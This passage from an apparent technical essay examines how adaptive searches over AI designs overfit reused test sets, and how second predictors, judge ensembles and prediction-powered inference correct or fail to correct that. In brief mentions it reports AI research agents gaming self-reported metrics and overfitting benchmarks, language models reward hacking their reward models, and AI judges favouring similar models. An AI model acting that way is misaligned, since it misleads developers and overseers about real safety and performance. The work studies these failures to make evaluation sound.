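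A limit of n² queries hardly restricts anyone in practice, since it would allow roughly 100 million queries on 10,000 items. The constants in the guarantees matter far more. De Stefani and Upfal (2019) calculated in *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level* that Thresholdout needs about 3.7 million held-out items to answer ten queries to within 5 points with 90% confidence, even with a budget of one. Giving each of the ten queries its own fresh items would take about 10,600 items in total. For 1,000 queries and a margin of 2 points, Thresholdout's theorem requires 43 million items and the Ladder's requires about 5.7 million.

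Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020) found in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* that the best worst-case bounds beat simple sample splitting only when both the dataset and the number of queries are large. They called this a major obstacle to using these methods.

De Stefani and Upfal's method, RadaBound, used only 4,000 held-out items in their experiments. It returns exact averages and stops when the designs tested so far could fit random noise too well. But it doesn't account for designs the search would have tried if the answers had been different, and the majority vote exploits this omission. After 2,000 random filters on 4,000 items, RadaBound's stopping rule would still accept a 10-point margin of error with 90% confidence, although the vote's score would be more than 15 points too high. Its guarantee therefore can't hold for every adaptive search.

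Guess and Check, the method of Rogers and colleagues, has a sounder basis. Any procedure, however unreliable, can use one part of the data to propose an estimate and a margin. The algorithm checks the proposal against the held-out part. If the proposal passes, the algorithm reveals only that it passed. If it fails, the algorithm releases a rounded held-out answer and applies a stricter check to later proposals, because it divides its error allowance among all the histories that could have occurred. In simulations, this method beat sample splitting with about 2,000 items or more, and answered roughly a hundred times as many queries as the tightest worst-case bound allowed. In one run of 40,000 queries on 30,000 items, only four proposals failed the check.

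### Reused benchmarks in practice

Researchers have reused public benchmarks for years without any of these protections, with less damage than the theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews the evidence. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two widely used image benchmarks, by following the original procedures. Models scored clearly lower on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over to the new ones, which suggests that reuse was not the main cause of the drop.

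That is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but less so for someone making a safety claim. If every design's harm rate is 3 percentage points higher on newly collected items, the ranking stays the same, but a claim that the chosen design's rate is below 5% may be false.

Also in 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a platform where participants see their scores on a public test set before a separate set decides the final ranking. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, although Dwork and colleagues had earlier pointed to Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing a held-out set causes it. Blum and Hardt examined one competition with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams, and the leading entries did no better on the public items than on the private ones.

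Several explanations may each be partly right. Competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand similar models act like far fewer distinct ones. A test set with many classes is harder to exploit, because learning that an answer is wrong doesn't reveal the right one. A filter with only two possible labels gets little of this protection. Researchers may also focus mainly on recent results, which limits how much they learn from the test set over time. Finally, Blum and Hardt point out that using the held-out set only to check whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best is in effect running the Ladder by hand.

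Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful designs are simple enough to describe in a few words. They had an AI research agent, built on Claude Opus, search for good models on eight tasks while it saw its scores on a validation set. A second agent summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (roughly, words or word pieces), and a third tried to reproduce the result from only that summary and the training data. The third agent matched the original result to within 5% in 38 of 41 cases. A summary this short can't contain many details of the validation items. But the formal bound is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 items, it still allows an error of nearly 20 points for a 32-token message.

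The same agents overfitted badly when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation items themselves and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. The third agent couldn't reproduce any of those 38 results from a short summary, and it also failed on 6 of the other 64. If a developer suspects that a search has exploited its test, trying to rebuild the winner from a short summary is therefore a useful check.

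### Automated searches over AI designs

An automated search can run far more queries than a Kaggle team and may receive much more than a score in return. *AIRA_2* (2026) gives two reasons why AI research agents score higher on validation than on test data. The agents game metrics that they report themselves, and using one validation set both to guide the search and to pick the final result leads to overfitting as the search gets longer. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) found that frontier language models searching for programs came to fit a reused benchmark even though no prompt encouraged them to cheat.

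A seemingly harmless failure report can show agents the expected answers. This happened in the first of two studies in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which compared two coding agents on Quran recitation data. For the second study, the experimenters removed the answers from the report, set aside 107 items from separate recordings, and scored each agent's final solution on those items without the agent's involvement.

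Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured how reusing a held-out set affects a system that repeatedly modifies itself. A small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. Under the simplest rule, the system adopted the change that scored best on a fixed set of 2,000 items, if it beat the current version. Over 30 runs, 75 of about 390 adopted changes brought no real improvement.

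Sun and colleagues' own method, REUSE, tells the search only which change it adopted, if any. In round t, after p adoptions with K candidates per round, the candidates could have arisen through C(t−1, p)·K^p different histories. REUSE therefore tests each new candidate at the level

α / [t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1)],

where α is the allowed chance of even one false adoption in the whole run. The test itself is the one Chen and Li used for updates, but the standard becomes very strict. In round 200, after three adoptions, a change that breaks nothing has to fix nearly 60 items instead of five.

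None of REUSE's roughly 96 adoptions was false, and its final classifiers improved by 7.02 points, compared with 7.04 under the simplest rule. The simplest rule's false adoptions therefore did almost no harm to its final result, and its total gain measured on the reused items was only 0.43 points too high. A plain Bonferroni correction for all 1,600 possible comparisons also avoided false adoptions, but its classifiers improved by only 2.35 points. REUSE probably did better because it uses most of its error allowance in the early rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find.

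A search over AI designs resembles the reassuring cases if it receives one score per design, can't access the items, and makes changes with large effects. It resembles the majority vote if it combines hundreds of small changes, each justified by a tiny gain, or if it can read the items or its own graded answers. The first kind of search may well overfit very little, but the developer can't know that in advance.

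*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a simpler problem, private testing on Chatbot Arena. If Meta had fixed its 27 variants in advance, the union bound would require only 8,700 items, compared with 4,600 for a single variant. The published score was misleading mainly because readers didn't know how many variants Meta had tested, and an automated search can try many more without their knowing.

### A search budget

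Before the search begins, the developer can put a price on information. One bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, doubles the number of possible histories, and so adds ln 2 / (2ε²) items to the requirement. For a margin of 2 points and 95% confidence, the rule is

held-out items = 4,600 + 870 × bits released.

Choosing among 1,000 fixed designs uses about 10 bits, the same as ten yes-or-no answers during the search. The table applies the rule to 1,000 queries. Its second row uses the version of the Ladder that Bertran and colleagues gave their agents. This version shows only whether a design is the new best, and it stops after a set number of improvements. On all eight tasks in their experiments, agents with this feedback did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

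| What the search learns during 1,000 queries | Held-out items needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing until all 1,000 designs are fixed | 13,200 |
| Whether each design is the new best, up to seven times | 51,000 |
| Exact scores in five batches, with new items for each batch | 66,000 |
| A yes or no about every design | 870,000 |
| An exact score after every design, with new items each time | 13 million |

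Batches are often the most practical choice. All the designs in a batch are fixed before the search receives any result on that batch's items, so the developer can then release every score and even the items. Dwork and colleagues proved a more general version of this result, in which the number of items needed grows with the number of rounds of adaptation and only slowly with the number of queries.

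Rare harms require fewer items per bit. Showing that a design with an observed harm rate of 3% has a true rate below 5% takes about 140 items per bit instead of 870. A set of 20,000 items can then support roughly 135 yes-or-no answers, compared with 17 under the general rule.

The query budget has to cover everyone who sees the results, including the staff who decide what the search tries next and other agents working on the same problem. Testing a revised version of a failed design counts as another query. Reading a transcript can't usefully be counted as a number of queries, because one transcript can reveal more than thousands of yes-or-no answers. Items whose transcripts have been read during the search belong in the development set.

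Certifying only the final winner takes much less data, since a separate set of about 4,600 items is enough. The developer should set those items aside first and run the budgeted queries on the rest.

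## Using a separately trained predictor as a second judge

Held-out items don't help a developer who can't afford to build and run the winning design, or who thinks it too dangerous. Such a developer can instead train a second predictor and have it score the winner. That score counts as fresh evidence only if the second predictor's error on the winner is unrelated to the error that helped the winner get selected. This matters more than the second predictor's accuracy, because a crude predictor with unrelated errors that average to zero gives a noisy but unbiased estimate, while an accurate one that shares the first predictor's mistakes repeats part of the first one's overestimate.

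### How much optimism remains

Suppose K designs are equally harmful. The first predictor's error on a design, e₁, has standard deviation σ₁, the second predictor's error, e₂, has standard deviation σ₂, and the two have correlation ρ. If the errors are normal, and errors on different designs are independent, then

e₂ = ρ(σ₂/σ₁)e₁ + u,

where u is independent of e₁. The search sees only the first predictor's scores, so it can't select on u, which averages to zero for the winner. The winner's e₁ averages −σ₁M, where M is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. The second predictor's score for the winner is therefore too low by an average of

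ρσ₂M.

With 1,000 designs, M is 3.24, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves about 1.6 standard deviations of optimism. If the designs differ in merit, the second score's optimism is ρσ₂/σ₁ times the first score's, by the same substitution. The table applies this to the running example, where both predictors have errors of 1 point and the winner's true harm rate averages 2.71%.

| Correlation between errors | Optimism left if designs are equally good, in standard deviations | Winner's average second score in the running example |
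|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.71% |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 2.14% |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.56% |
| 0.75 | 2.43 | 0.99% |
| 1 | 3.24 | 0.42% |

Even with a correlation of zero, the second score is a single measurement with a standard error of 1 point, so the average upper limit is 4.4%. More real trials would lower that limit, but running the same predictor on the same design again mostly repeats the same error.

The developer can't work out the error correlation from the scores either. In the running example with an error correlation of 0.5, each predictor's scores have a variance of 2 and the two sets have a correlation of 0.75. These figures would be the same if the true rates had a variance of 1.5 and the errors were independent, or if all the designs were equally harmful and the errors had a correlation of 0.75. In each case, the winner scores an average of 0.42% with the first predictor and 1.56% with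 the second. But its true harm rate averages 2.71% in the running example, 1.56% if the errors are independent, and 5% if the designs are equally harmful.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that for any panel of AI judges, an error that all the judges share can't be detected from their scores alone, because relabelling the error as true quality leaves every score unchanged. Disagreement between judges measures only the part of their errors that they don't share.

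### Why separate training data is not enough

Training the two predictors on separate data looks like the obvious way to make their errors independent. It works for random errors, which come from the particular examples in each training set. But a predictor can also have systematic errors, which come back when someone trains the same kind of model on another sample of the same kind of data. If each predictor's error is the sum of a shared systematic part c and an independent random part u, the correlation is

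ρ = Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(u)).

Extra training data shrinks u but may leave c alone. Two predictors can then become more accurate and more correlated at the same time.

Bastani and colleagues work this out for rules that assign treatments to people, where a higher outcome is better. Let q(x, t) be the true expected outcome for person x under treatment t, and q̂(x, t) the evaluating model's estimate. If the learned rule gives person x the treatment π(x), the evaluation overstates the rule's value by

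E[q̂(X, π(X)) − q(X, π(X))].

Training q̂ on separate data makes it statistically independent of π. Independence brings this average to zero only if q̂ is also unbiased for the people and treatments that π pairs up. If π was learned from a model with the same systematic errors as q̂, it will favour the pairings that both models overestimate.

Their simplest example has one treatment setting t between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises linearly from zero at t = 0 to a peak y at t = t₀, then falls linearly back to zero at t = 1. An analyst with unlimited, noise-free data spread evenly over all settings fits a straight line through the origin. Its slope is (1 + t₀)y/2, so the line is highest at t = 1, where the true outcome is zero. If the peak is at t₀ = 0.99, the line accounts for 96% of the variation in outcomes and predicts 99.5% of y at t = 1. An analyst who fits a second line to separate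 data gets the same line, and so the same wrong prediction, which the second fit appears to confirm.

Real outcomes rarely collapse like that over 1% of a range. Bastani and colleagues concede this, but argue that realistic problems have many dimensions, and so many more regions where a model can be badly wrong without losing much average accuracy. An AI developer who searches over dozens of training settings has a problem of this kind.

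A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In their other example, an agency sends refugees to location A or B, and a refugee's outcome in either location is bx plus noise, where x is a personal trait that averages zero. Because the agency has sent almost everyone to B, it can't tell from the data whether the trait matters everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large coefficients, splits the effect evenly and predicts bx in B but bx/2 in A. Choosing the location with the better prediction therefore sends everyone with a negative x to A, for a predicted average gain of about 0.2b, when the true gain is zero. Models trained on separate samples split the effect the same way, so a second model would predict the same false gain.

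This model could have represented the truth, and its average error on past data shrinks to zero as the data grow. In the proof, though, assignments to A become rarer as the data grow. If a fixed share of refugees went to A, enough data would eventually remove the bias. In practice, then, the training data need to cover the region where the search ends up. A search for unusually safe designs tends to end up where data are scarce.

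Researchers seldom check for this. Bastani and colleagues looked for papers in the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement as a main result. They found 55, of which 53 measured the improvement with a model's predictions. Thirty-five of the 53 used the same model that had chosen the decision. Only four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data, the safeguard that fails in the two examples. Twenty-five defended their estimates by citing the model's accuracy. Nine gave confidence intervals, none of which accounted for the optimisation.

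### Imaginary and real gains in refugee matching

Bastani and colleagues then simulated a real use of such models. In 2018, Kirk Bansak and others proposed an algorithm that assigns refugees in the United States to the locations where a model predicts they are most likely to find work. Published estimates of the gain in employment from this and a similar system range from 22% to 75%. The simulation copied the reported mix of refugees and the 43 locations, but made each refugee's chance of employment the average of a personal factor and a location factor. Since every location had a fixed number of places, no reassignment could change the expected employment rate.

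Each model was trained on 33,000 simulated refugees and then used to assign 1,000 new ones. Gradient-boosted trees, the type of model in the 2018 study, predicted an employment gain of around 60%. A penalised logistic regression and a set of random forests predicted smaller gains.

Bastani and colleagues also evaluated the assignments with new models, each trained on a bootstrap sample (a random resample of the original training data). With logistic regression, there was at least as much bias as before. With boosted trees, the bias shrank but remained large. With random forests, most of the bias disappeared, though not in every version of the simulation. Because bootstrap samples overlap, these results don't show how much bias would remain with fully separate data, so the case against separate data rests on the two theoretical examples.

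Inverse probability weighting is an unbiased alternative that uses real outcomes. It uses only the refugees whom the agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them, and gives more weight to those who had been unlikely to go there. With 43 locations there are few such refugees, so the estimates vary widely. Bastani and colleagues call this the "medium data" problem, in which there are enough data to train a convincing model but too few to check the gains it predicts.

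The refugee researchers received the critique before it was published. In response, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, re-evaluated the algorithm on real records from a large resettlement agency. With the original data and models, the model's own predictions gave an estimated gain of 13.2 percentage points over an employment rate of 33.7%. Inverse probability weighting gave 14.2 points (95% interval −0.4 to 28.8), and a version that adds model predictions to reduce noise gave 9.6 points (interval −4.5 to 23.6).

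Bansak and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer data, other models and different ways of estimating the weights. All 30 of the resulting estimates were positive, from 1.6 to 20.7 points, although six of the intervals clearly included zero. The estimates aren't independent, because they reuse many of the same refugees' outcomes. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. The evidence does make it unlikely that there was no real gain, but an interval from −0.4 to 28.8 is compatible with a true gain half as large as the model predicted.

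The simulation doesn't contradict the real data, because it shows that the evaluation method can produce a large estimated gain where there is none, not that the real algorithm fails. Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models may have avoided this bias because both kinds pull extreme predictions towards the average, so they may have understated how much the best matches help. Shared systematic errors can therefore make a winner look better or worse than it is, and only real outcomes could show which happened here.

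### Three scores for one molecule

In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) tested what happens to a second predictor's score during a search for drug molecules. They split molecules known to be active or inactive against a biological target into two halves and trained three random forests. One forest, trained on the first half, guided the search. A "model control" was trained on the same half with a different random seed, and a "data control" was trained on the other half. Three search algorithms then generated molecules to maximise the guiding forest's score, with ten runs each on three targets.

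The guiding score rose, but both control scores lagged behind and sometimes fell. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, an online summary of the study, notes that the gap was larger for the data control. This fits the formula, since forests trained on the same data should share more of their errors. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of one model and one dataset, and advised stopping it when the control scores stop rising.

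Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, objected that nobody had checked whether the forests agreed before the search began. They set aside a tenth of the molecules, trained the three forests on the rest and compared their scores on the reserved molecules and close chemical relatives. For the ones of these molecules that the guiding forest scored highest, its scores already differed from the data control's by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one target, molecules that the guiding forest scored between 0.5 and 0.6 had data-control scores below 0.2. The datasets had only 667 to 842 molecules each, and as few as 40 active ones.

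From these comparisons, Langevin and colleagues predicted the control scores they would see if the search only found molecules with high guiding scores. The actual control scores did not fall below the predicted range. The researchers then built two cases in which the forests agreed beforehand, one by giving the halves closely matched molecules and the other by making the forests less prone to overfitting. The gap largely disappeared, but they had also changed the search's starting molecules, so better agreement may not be the only reason.

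The objection changes the explanation for the gap more than it weakens the warning. Picking the highest-scoring molecules from a reserved set is already a small search, so some of the gap that Langevin and colleagues found there comes from the optimizer's curse. Their result suggests that the search algorithms did no worse than select on a noisy score. It also suggests a useful check. Before searching, developers can compare the two predictors on reserved designs with high first scores. If the second score is much lower for those designs, it will probably be much lower for the winner too.

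But when the gap is small, the predictors may both be right or may share their errors. Neither experiment can distinguish these cases, because nobody made and tested the generated molecules. Langevin and colleagues found that some molecules scored highly by all three forests were chemically implausible, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. The forests estimated only biological activity, so their agreement couldn't reveal this problem.

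### Shared errors among language models

Two large language models may be less independent than a developer hopes, even if different companies made them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, which 349 models had answered, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

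Among the 349 models, the base rate of agreement when two models were both wrong was roughly 40%. Coming from the same company added only about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture added about 8. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on over 99% of the questions both got wrong.

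Shared errors distort evaluation because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, showed that the bias is not limited to models from the same company. They measured how much more two models agree than their accuracies alone would produce, and compared this with the marks nine judges gave other models' answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model as right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate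 on a multiple-choice version of the test.

Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. An early analysis suggested that an unusual architecture might not be enough to prevent this similarity. These comparisons used multiple-choice tests and can't show what causes it.

Studies from 2026 have measured the correlation between judges' errors. The formula given earlier for clustered trials converts that correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, making the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

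*SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, found correlations of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models.

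If predictors of harm rates had similar correlations, a second predictor from the same family (0.53) would leave 1.7 standard deviations of optimism after a search of 1,000 equally good designs. One from another family (0.34) would leave 1.1, and even a correlation of 0.24 would leave 0.8. These figures are rough guides because the studies measured right and wrong verdicts on ordinary test items, not on items found by searching for ones that would fool the judges.

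### Ensembles of reward models

In language model training, a reward model is a predictor, trained on people's preferences between answers, that scores new answers. A developer can use it to pick the best of many answers or to train the language model to produce answers that score well. Either way, the language model can exploit the reward model's mistakes, whether by learning to or by chance, which researchers call reward hacking. In an early study from 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues used artificially generated preferences and argued that combining several reward models into an ensemble was an effective defence.

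Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the idea with human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained a model five times with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each version. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. When one reward model picked the best of several answers, others from the same pretraining run scored its picks higher than those from different runs did. Reward models that shared a pretraining run therefore repeated part of the overestimate, even though their later training used different random seeds.

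Ensembles of five reward models did better than single ones, especially when each member had its own pretraining run. In a summarisation task, outputs chosen by an ensemble with separate pretraining runs beat ordinary outputs 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single model. But when Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against the ensembles, they found five kinds of reward hacking that averaging didn't prevent. About half of an assistant's answers became lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when training rewarded quality, and became short and lost their numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. The ensemble couldn't correct these problems because all its members rewarded them.

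The study also shows why a second judge's training labels matter. It used two evaluators, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those data. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking, which suggests that the larger reward model had overstated the results.

Later work explains these findings. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that enlarging an ensemble removes its members' independent errors, and that training against it then converges on whatever bias they share. In the notation used above, the error of an average of J equally good predictors has a standard deviation of

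σ√(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If the predictors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging even an unlimited number of predictors would leave errors 0.71 times as large as one predictor's. If a search used this ensemble to choose among 1,000 equally good designs, the ensemble would overestimate the chosen design by 2.3 standard deviations. A single second predictor that the search never used would overestimate it by 1.6.

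Afrin and Shihab measured the benefit on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. Their judges chose among 32 answers from a small language model. Averaging five judges instead of using one reduced the overstatement and raised the share of problems for which a right answer was picked by 2.8 percentage points. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average. The averaged judges picked a right answer for only 10% of the test problems. For another 27%, they picked a wrong answer when a right one was available. In a separate audit, panels of four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges.

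### Requirements for a useful second predictor

The second predictor's data should come from a different source, not just a different random half of the same dataset. For instance, if the first predictor learned from laboratory tests of small models, records of incidents with deployed models might cover cases that the tests missed. The labels should also come from a separate source. If one automated grader labelled both datasets, both predictors will learn to overlook the harms it misses. Labels produced by the first predictor, or by a closely related model, are even worse. A different architecture and pretraining run should also help, but judging by Kim and colleagues' figures, a different architecture alone seems to remove only a small part of the correlation.

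The second predictor must also have no contact with the search. The developer should freeze it beforehand, keep its scores from everyone involved in the search, and avoid training any candidate on its outputs. Suppose a developer uses it to score 20 equally good finalists and keeps the one with the best score. Even if its errors are independent of the first predictor's, its score for the chosen design will be too optimistic by an average of 1.87 standard deviations of its error. Stopping a search when the control score stops rising, as Renz and colleagues advise, may well produce a better molecule, but it also makes the control score part of the search.

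After taking these precautions, the developer still has to measure the correlation. That requires designs with known real harm rates that neither predictor saw in training and that the first predictor scores well. Winners and near-winners of earlier searches are much better test cases than random designs. In the earlier example, a blind spot affects five of 1,000 designs, which do harm in 20% of trials although their scores centre on 1%. If the second predictor has the same blind spot and otherwise independent errors, a check on 100 random designs will miss all five about six times in ten, and the correlation will then look close to zero. Yet one of the five usually wins the search, and the second predictor also scores it at about 1%.

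Noise in the real harm rates can mislead in the other direction, by making the two predictors' errors look more correlated than they are. If the developer estimates each rate from a few hundred trials, a chance error in that estimate makes both predictions look wrong in the same way. With predictor errors of 1 point and a true correlation of 0.5, a standard error of 1 point in the real rates would make the correlation appear to be 0.75. Afrin and Shihab address this by using two independent references. Here the developer can split each design's trials into two halves, compare the first predictor with one half and the second predictor with the other, and compute the covariance of the two sets of differences. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so on average it adds nothing to the covariance.

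The correlation estimate will still be rough. With 30 designs and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.73, even if the real rates are exact. After a search of 1,000 equally good designs, the remaining optimism could therefore be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.4 standard deviations. The average gap between the second predictor's scores and the real rates of earlier winners measures this optimism more directly, and such real outcomes can also be used to correct the predictions.

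A second predictor that meets these requirements is most useful for rejecting designs. In the running example with a correlation of 0.5, a winner that scores 0.42% has an expected harm rate of 2.71%. If the second predictor also gives it 0.42%, the expected rate falls only to 2.38%, because a low second score was likely anyway. If it gives 5%, the expected rate rises to 3.69%, and the developer has good reason to consider other designs. With a correlation of 0.9, a matching second score lowers the expected rate only to 2.65%, while a second score of 5% raises it to 3.83%.

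A mistake also does less harm when the predictor is used as a filter than when it replaces a real test. If a filter wrongly rejects a safe design, the developer loses one candidate out of many, and a harmful design that slips through still has to pass a real test. If agreement between predictors replaced that test, a mistake they share would reach users, so the certificate has to be based on real trials of the winner.

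## Combining a few real tests with many predictions

A certificate must be based on real trials of the winner, but predictions can make an estimate from a few trials more precise. The developer applies a predictor to many cases, measures its average error on a few cases with known real outcomes, and corrects for that error.

### Prediction-powered inference

The expensive part of a real test is often the grading. Suppose a developer can cheaply run the frozen winner on 101,000 tasks, but has experts to judge only 1,000 of the transcripts, chosen at random. An automated grader judges all of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two kinds of verdict. Write Y for the expert's verdict on a transcript (1 for harm, 0 for none) and f for the grader's. The estimated harm rate is

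(1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yⱼ − fⱼ),

where the first sum runs over the N transcripts that only the grader judged and the second over the n that the experts judged too. The first term is the average prediction and the second is the grader's average error. If the grader misses more harms than it wrongly reports, the second term adds the difference back. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the grader is bad. Its standard error is

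√(Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n),

so with a large N, the precision depends almost entirely on how much the grader's errors vary.

Suppose the true harm rate is 2.7%, and the grader catches 70% of harms and flags one in a thousand harmless transcripts. It flags 1.99% of the 100,000 transcripts that the experts don't see. In the 1,000 they review, the experts find 27 harms. The grader catches 19 of these and raises one false alarm, so it flags 20 transcripts instead of 27, an undercount of 0.7 percentage points. Adding this to 1.99% gives a corrected estimate of about 2.7%.

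The table compares this grader with worse ones. The last column shows how many expert verdicts would give the same precision without a grader.

| Grader | Standard error, in points | Equivalent expert verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 1,000 |
| Catches 70% of harms, flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts | 0.30 | 2,850 |
| Catches every harm, flags 5% of harmless transcripts | 0.69 | 560 |
| The same grader, with its verdicts multiplied by 0.36 | 0.42 | 1,500 |
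| Flags 20% of transcripts at random | 1.37 | 140 |

A grader that never misses a harm can be worse than no grader, because its false alarms can add more noise than its correct verdicts remove. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that when experts judge only a small share of the cases, the predictions help only if Var(f) is less than 2Cov(Y, f). Later versions of the method multiply the predictions by a weight. When N is large, the ideal weight is Cov(Y, f)/Var(f), which is close to zero for a useless grader. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) notes that the original method can be less precise than using the real labels alone, but that several later versions cannot be, at least in large samples.

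The gain is less certain when harms are rare. A normal approximation gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 3.2% with the first grader and 3.5% with the experts alone. But the experts found only nine mistakes by the grader, too few to trust the approximation. A cautious calculation that sets an exact limit on missed harms and makes no downward correction for false alarms gives an upper limit of 3.6%, compared with an exact limit of 3.7% from the experts' verdicts alone.

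The method requires experts to judge a random sample of transcripts, and a grader trained on other data. Song and colleagues call reusing the training data "double-dipping" and show on a dataset of house prices that it makes the intervals too narrow. The method still works if the search used the grader. The winner may well have won because the grader misses some of its harms, but the experts judge the winner's own transcripts, so their verdicts measure those misses. Expert verdicts on other designs could not replace these, since the grader may be right about those designs and wrong about the winner.

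### Weighting the real outcomes

A developer may want experts to review suspicious transcripts more often than ordinary ones. A plain average of their verdicts would then overstate the rate of harm. Inverse-probability weighting, the method from the refugee studies, corrects this by dividing each verdict by the probability that the experts would see that transcript. If they review one in a hundred transcripts from a group, each harm they find there counts as a hundred.

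Adding predictions gives the estimate

(1/N) Σ [fᵢ + (Dᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − fᵢ)],

where N now counts all the transcripts, Dᵢ is 1 if an expert judged transcript i and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability of that. Setting every prediction to zero gives back plain inverse-probability weighting, as *Data Integration in Causal Inference* (2021) points out for the general case. Setting every π to the same known value gives, in essence, prediction-powered inference.

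Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust because in large samples it is right if either the probabilities or the predictions are right. The predictions are right if f gives the true chance of harm for each kind of transcript. A developer who draws the experts' sample by a random rule knows the probabilities exactly, so the estimate is right in large samples however wrong the predictions are. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) makes the same point, that a poor predictor may reduce precision but doesn't add bias. Bansak and colleagues used this form for one of the estimates in their study of refugees, but they had less protection against wrong predictions because they had to estimate the probabilities from the agency's past decisions.

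All of this still requires the developer to build and run the winning design. The developer could avoid this only by using real outcomes from other designs, which requires stronger assumptions.

### Choosing how to generate designs

Fannjiang and Park (2025), in *Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design*, borrow outcomes in this way to design proteins and RNA. A design algorithm uses a predictor to propose new molecules, and its settings control how much these differ from molecules already measured. Molecules that differ more have better predicted outcomes, but the predictions are less reliable. Fannjiang and Park want to choose the settings before anyone makes the molecules.

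The user first states a success criterion, E[g(Y)] ≥ τ, for the whole batch of molecules that a configuration would produce, where Y is a molecule's measured property. With g(Y) = Y, the batch's average has to reach τ. If g(Y) is 1 for molecules above some level and 0 for the rest, setting τ = 0.1 means that at least 10% of the batch has to exceed that level. The user also lists the configurations to consider, which Fannjiang and Park call the menu, and keeps some measured molecules out of the training data for every predictor on it.

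The held-out molecules usually differ from those a configuration would produce, so the method reweights them. Let w(x) be the probability that the configuration produces molecule x, divided by the probability of x under the process that generated the held-out set. The estimate for the configuration is

(1/N) Σ g(f(xᵢ)) + (1/n) Σ w(xⱼ)[g(yⱼ) − g(f(xⱼ))],

with N new designs in the first sum and n held-out molecules in the second. Suppose half of the held-out molecules are of type A and half of type B, and a configuration would produce 10% A and 90% B. The weights are then 0.2 and 1.8. If the predictor is right about A and overestimates B by 2 units, its plain average error is 1 unit, but the weighted average is 1.8, which is the correct figure for that configuration.

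Dividing the difference between the estimate and τ by its standard error gives a p-value, an upper bound on the chance that a configuration that fails the criterion would produce a result at least this good. With M configurations on the menu and an allowed error of α, the Bonferroni correction selects those with p-values of at most α/M. The user can then choose any of them, for instance based on the variety of their molecules, because the chance that even one of them fails the criterion is at most α.

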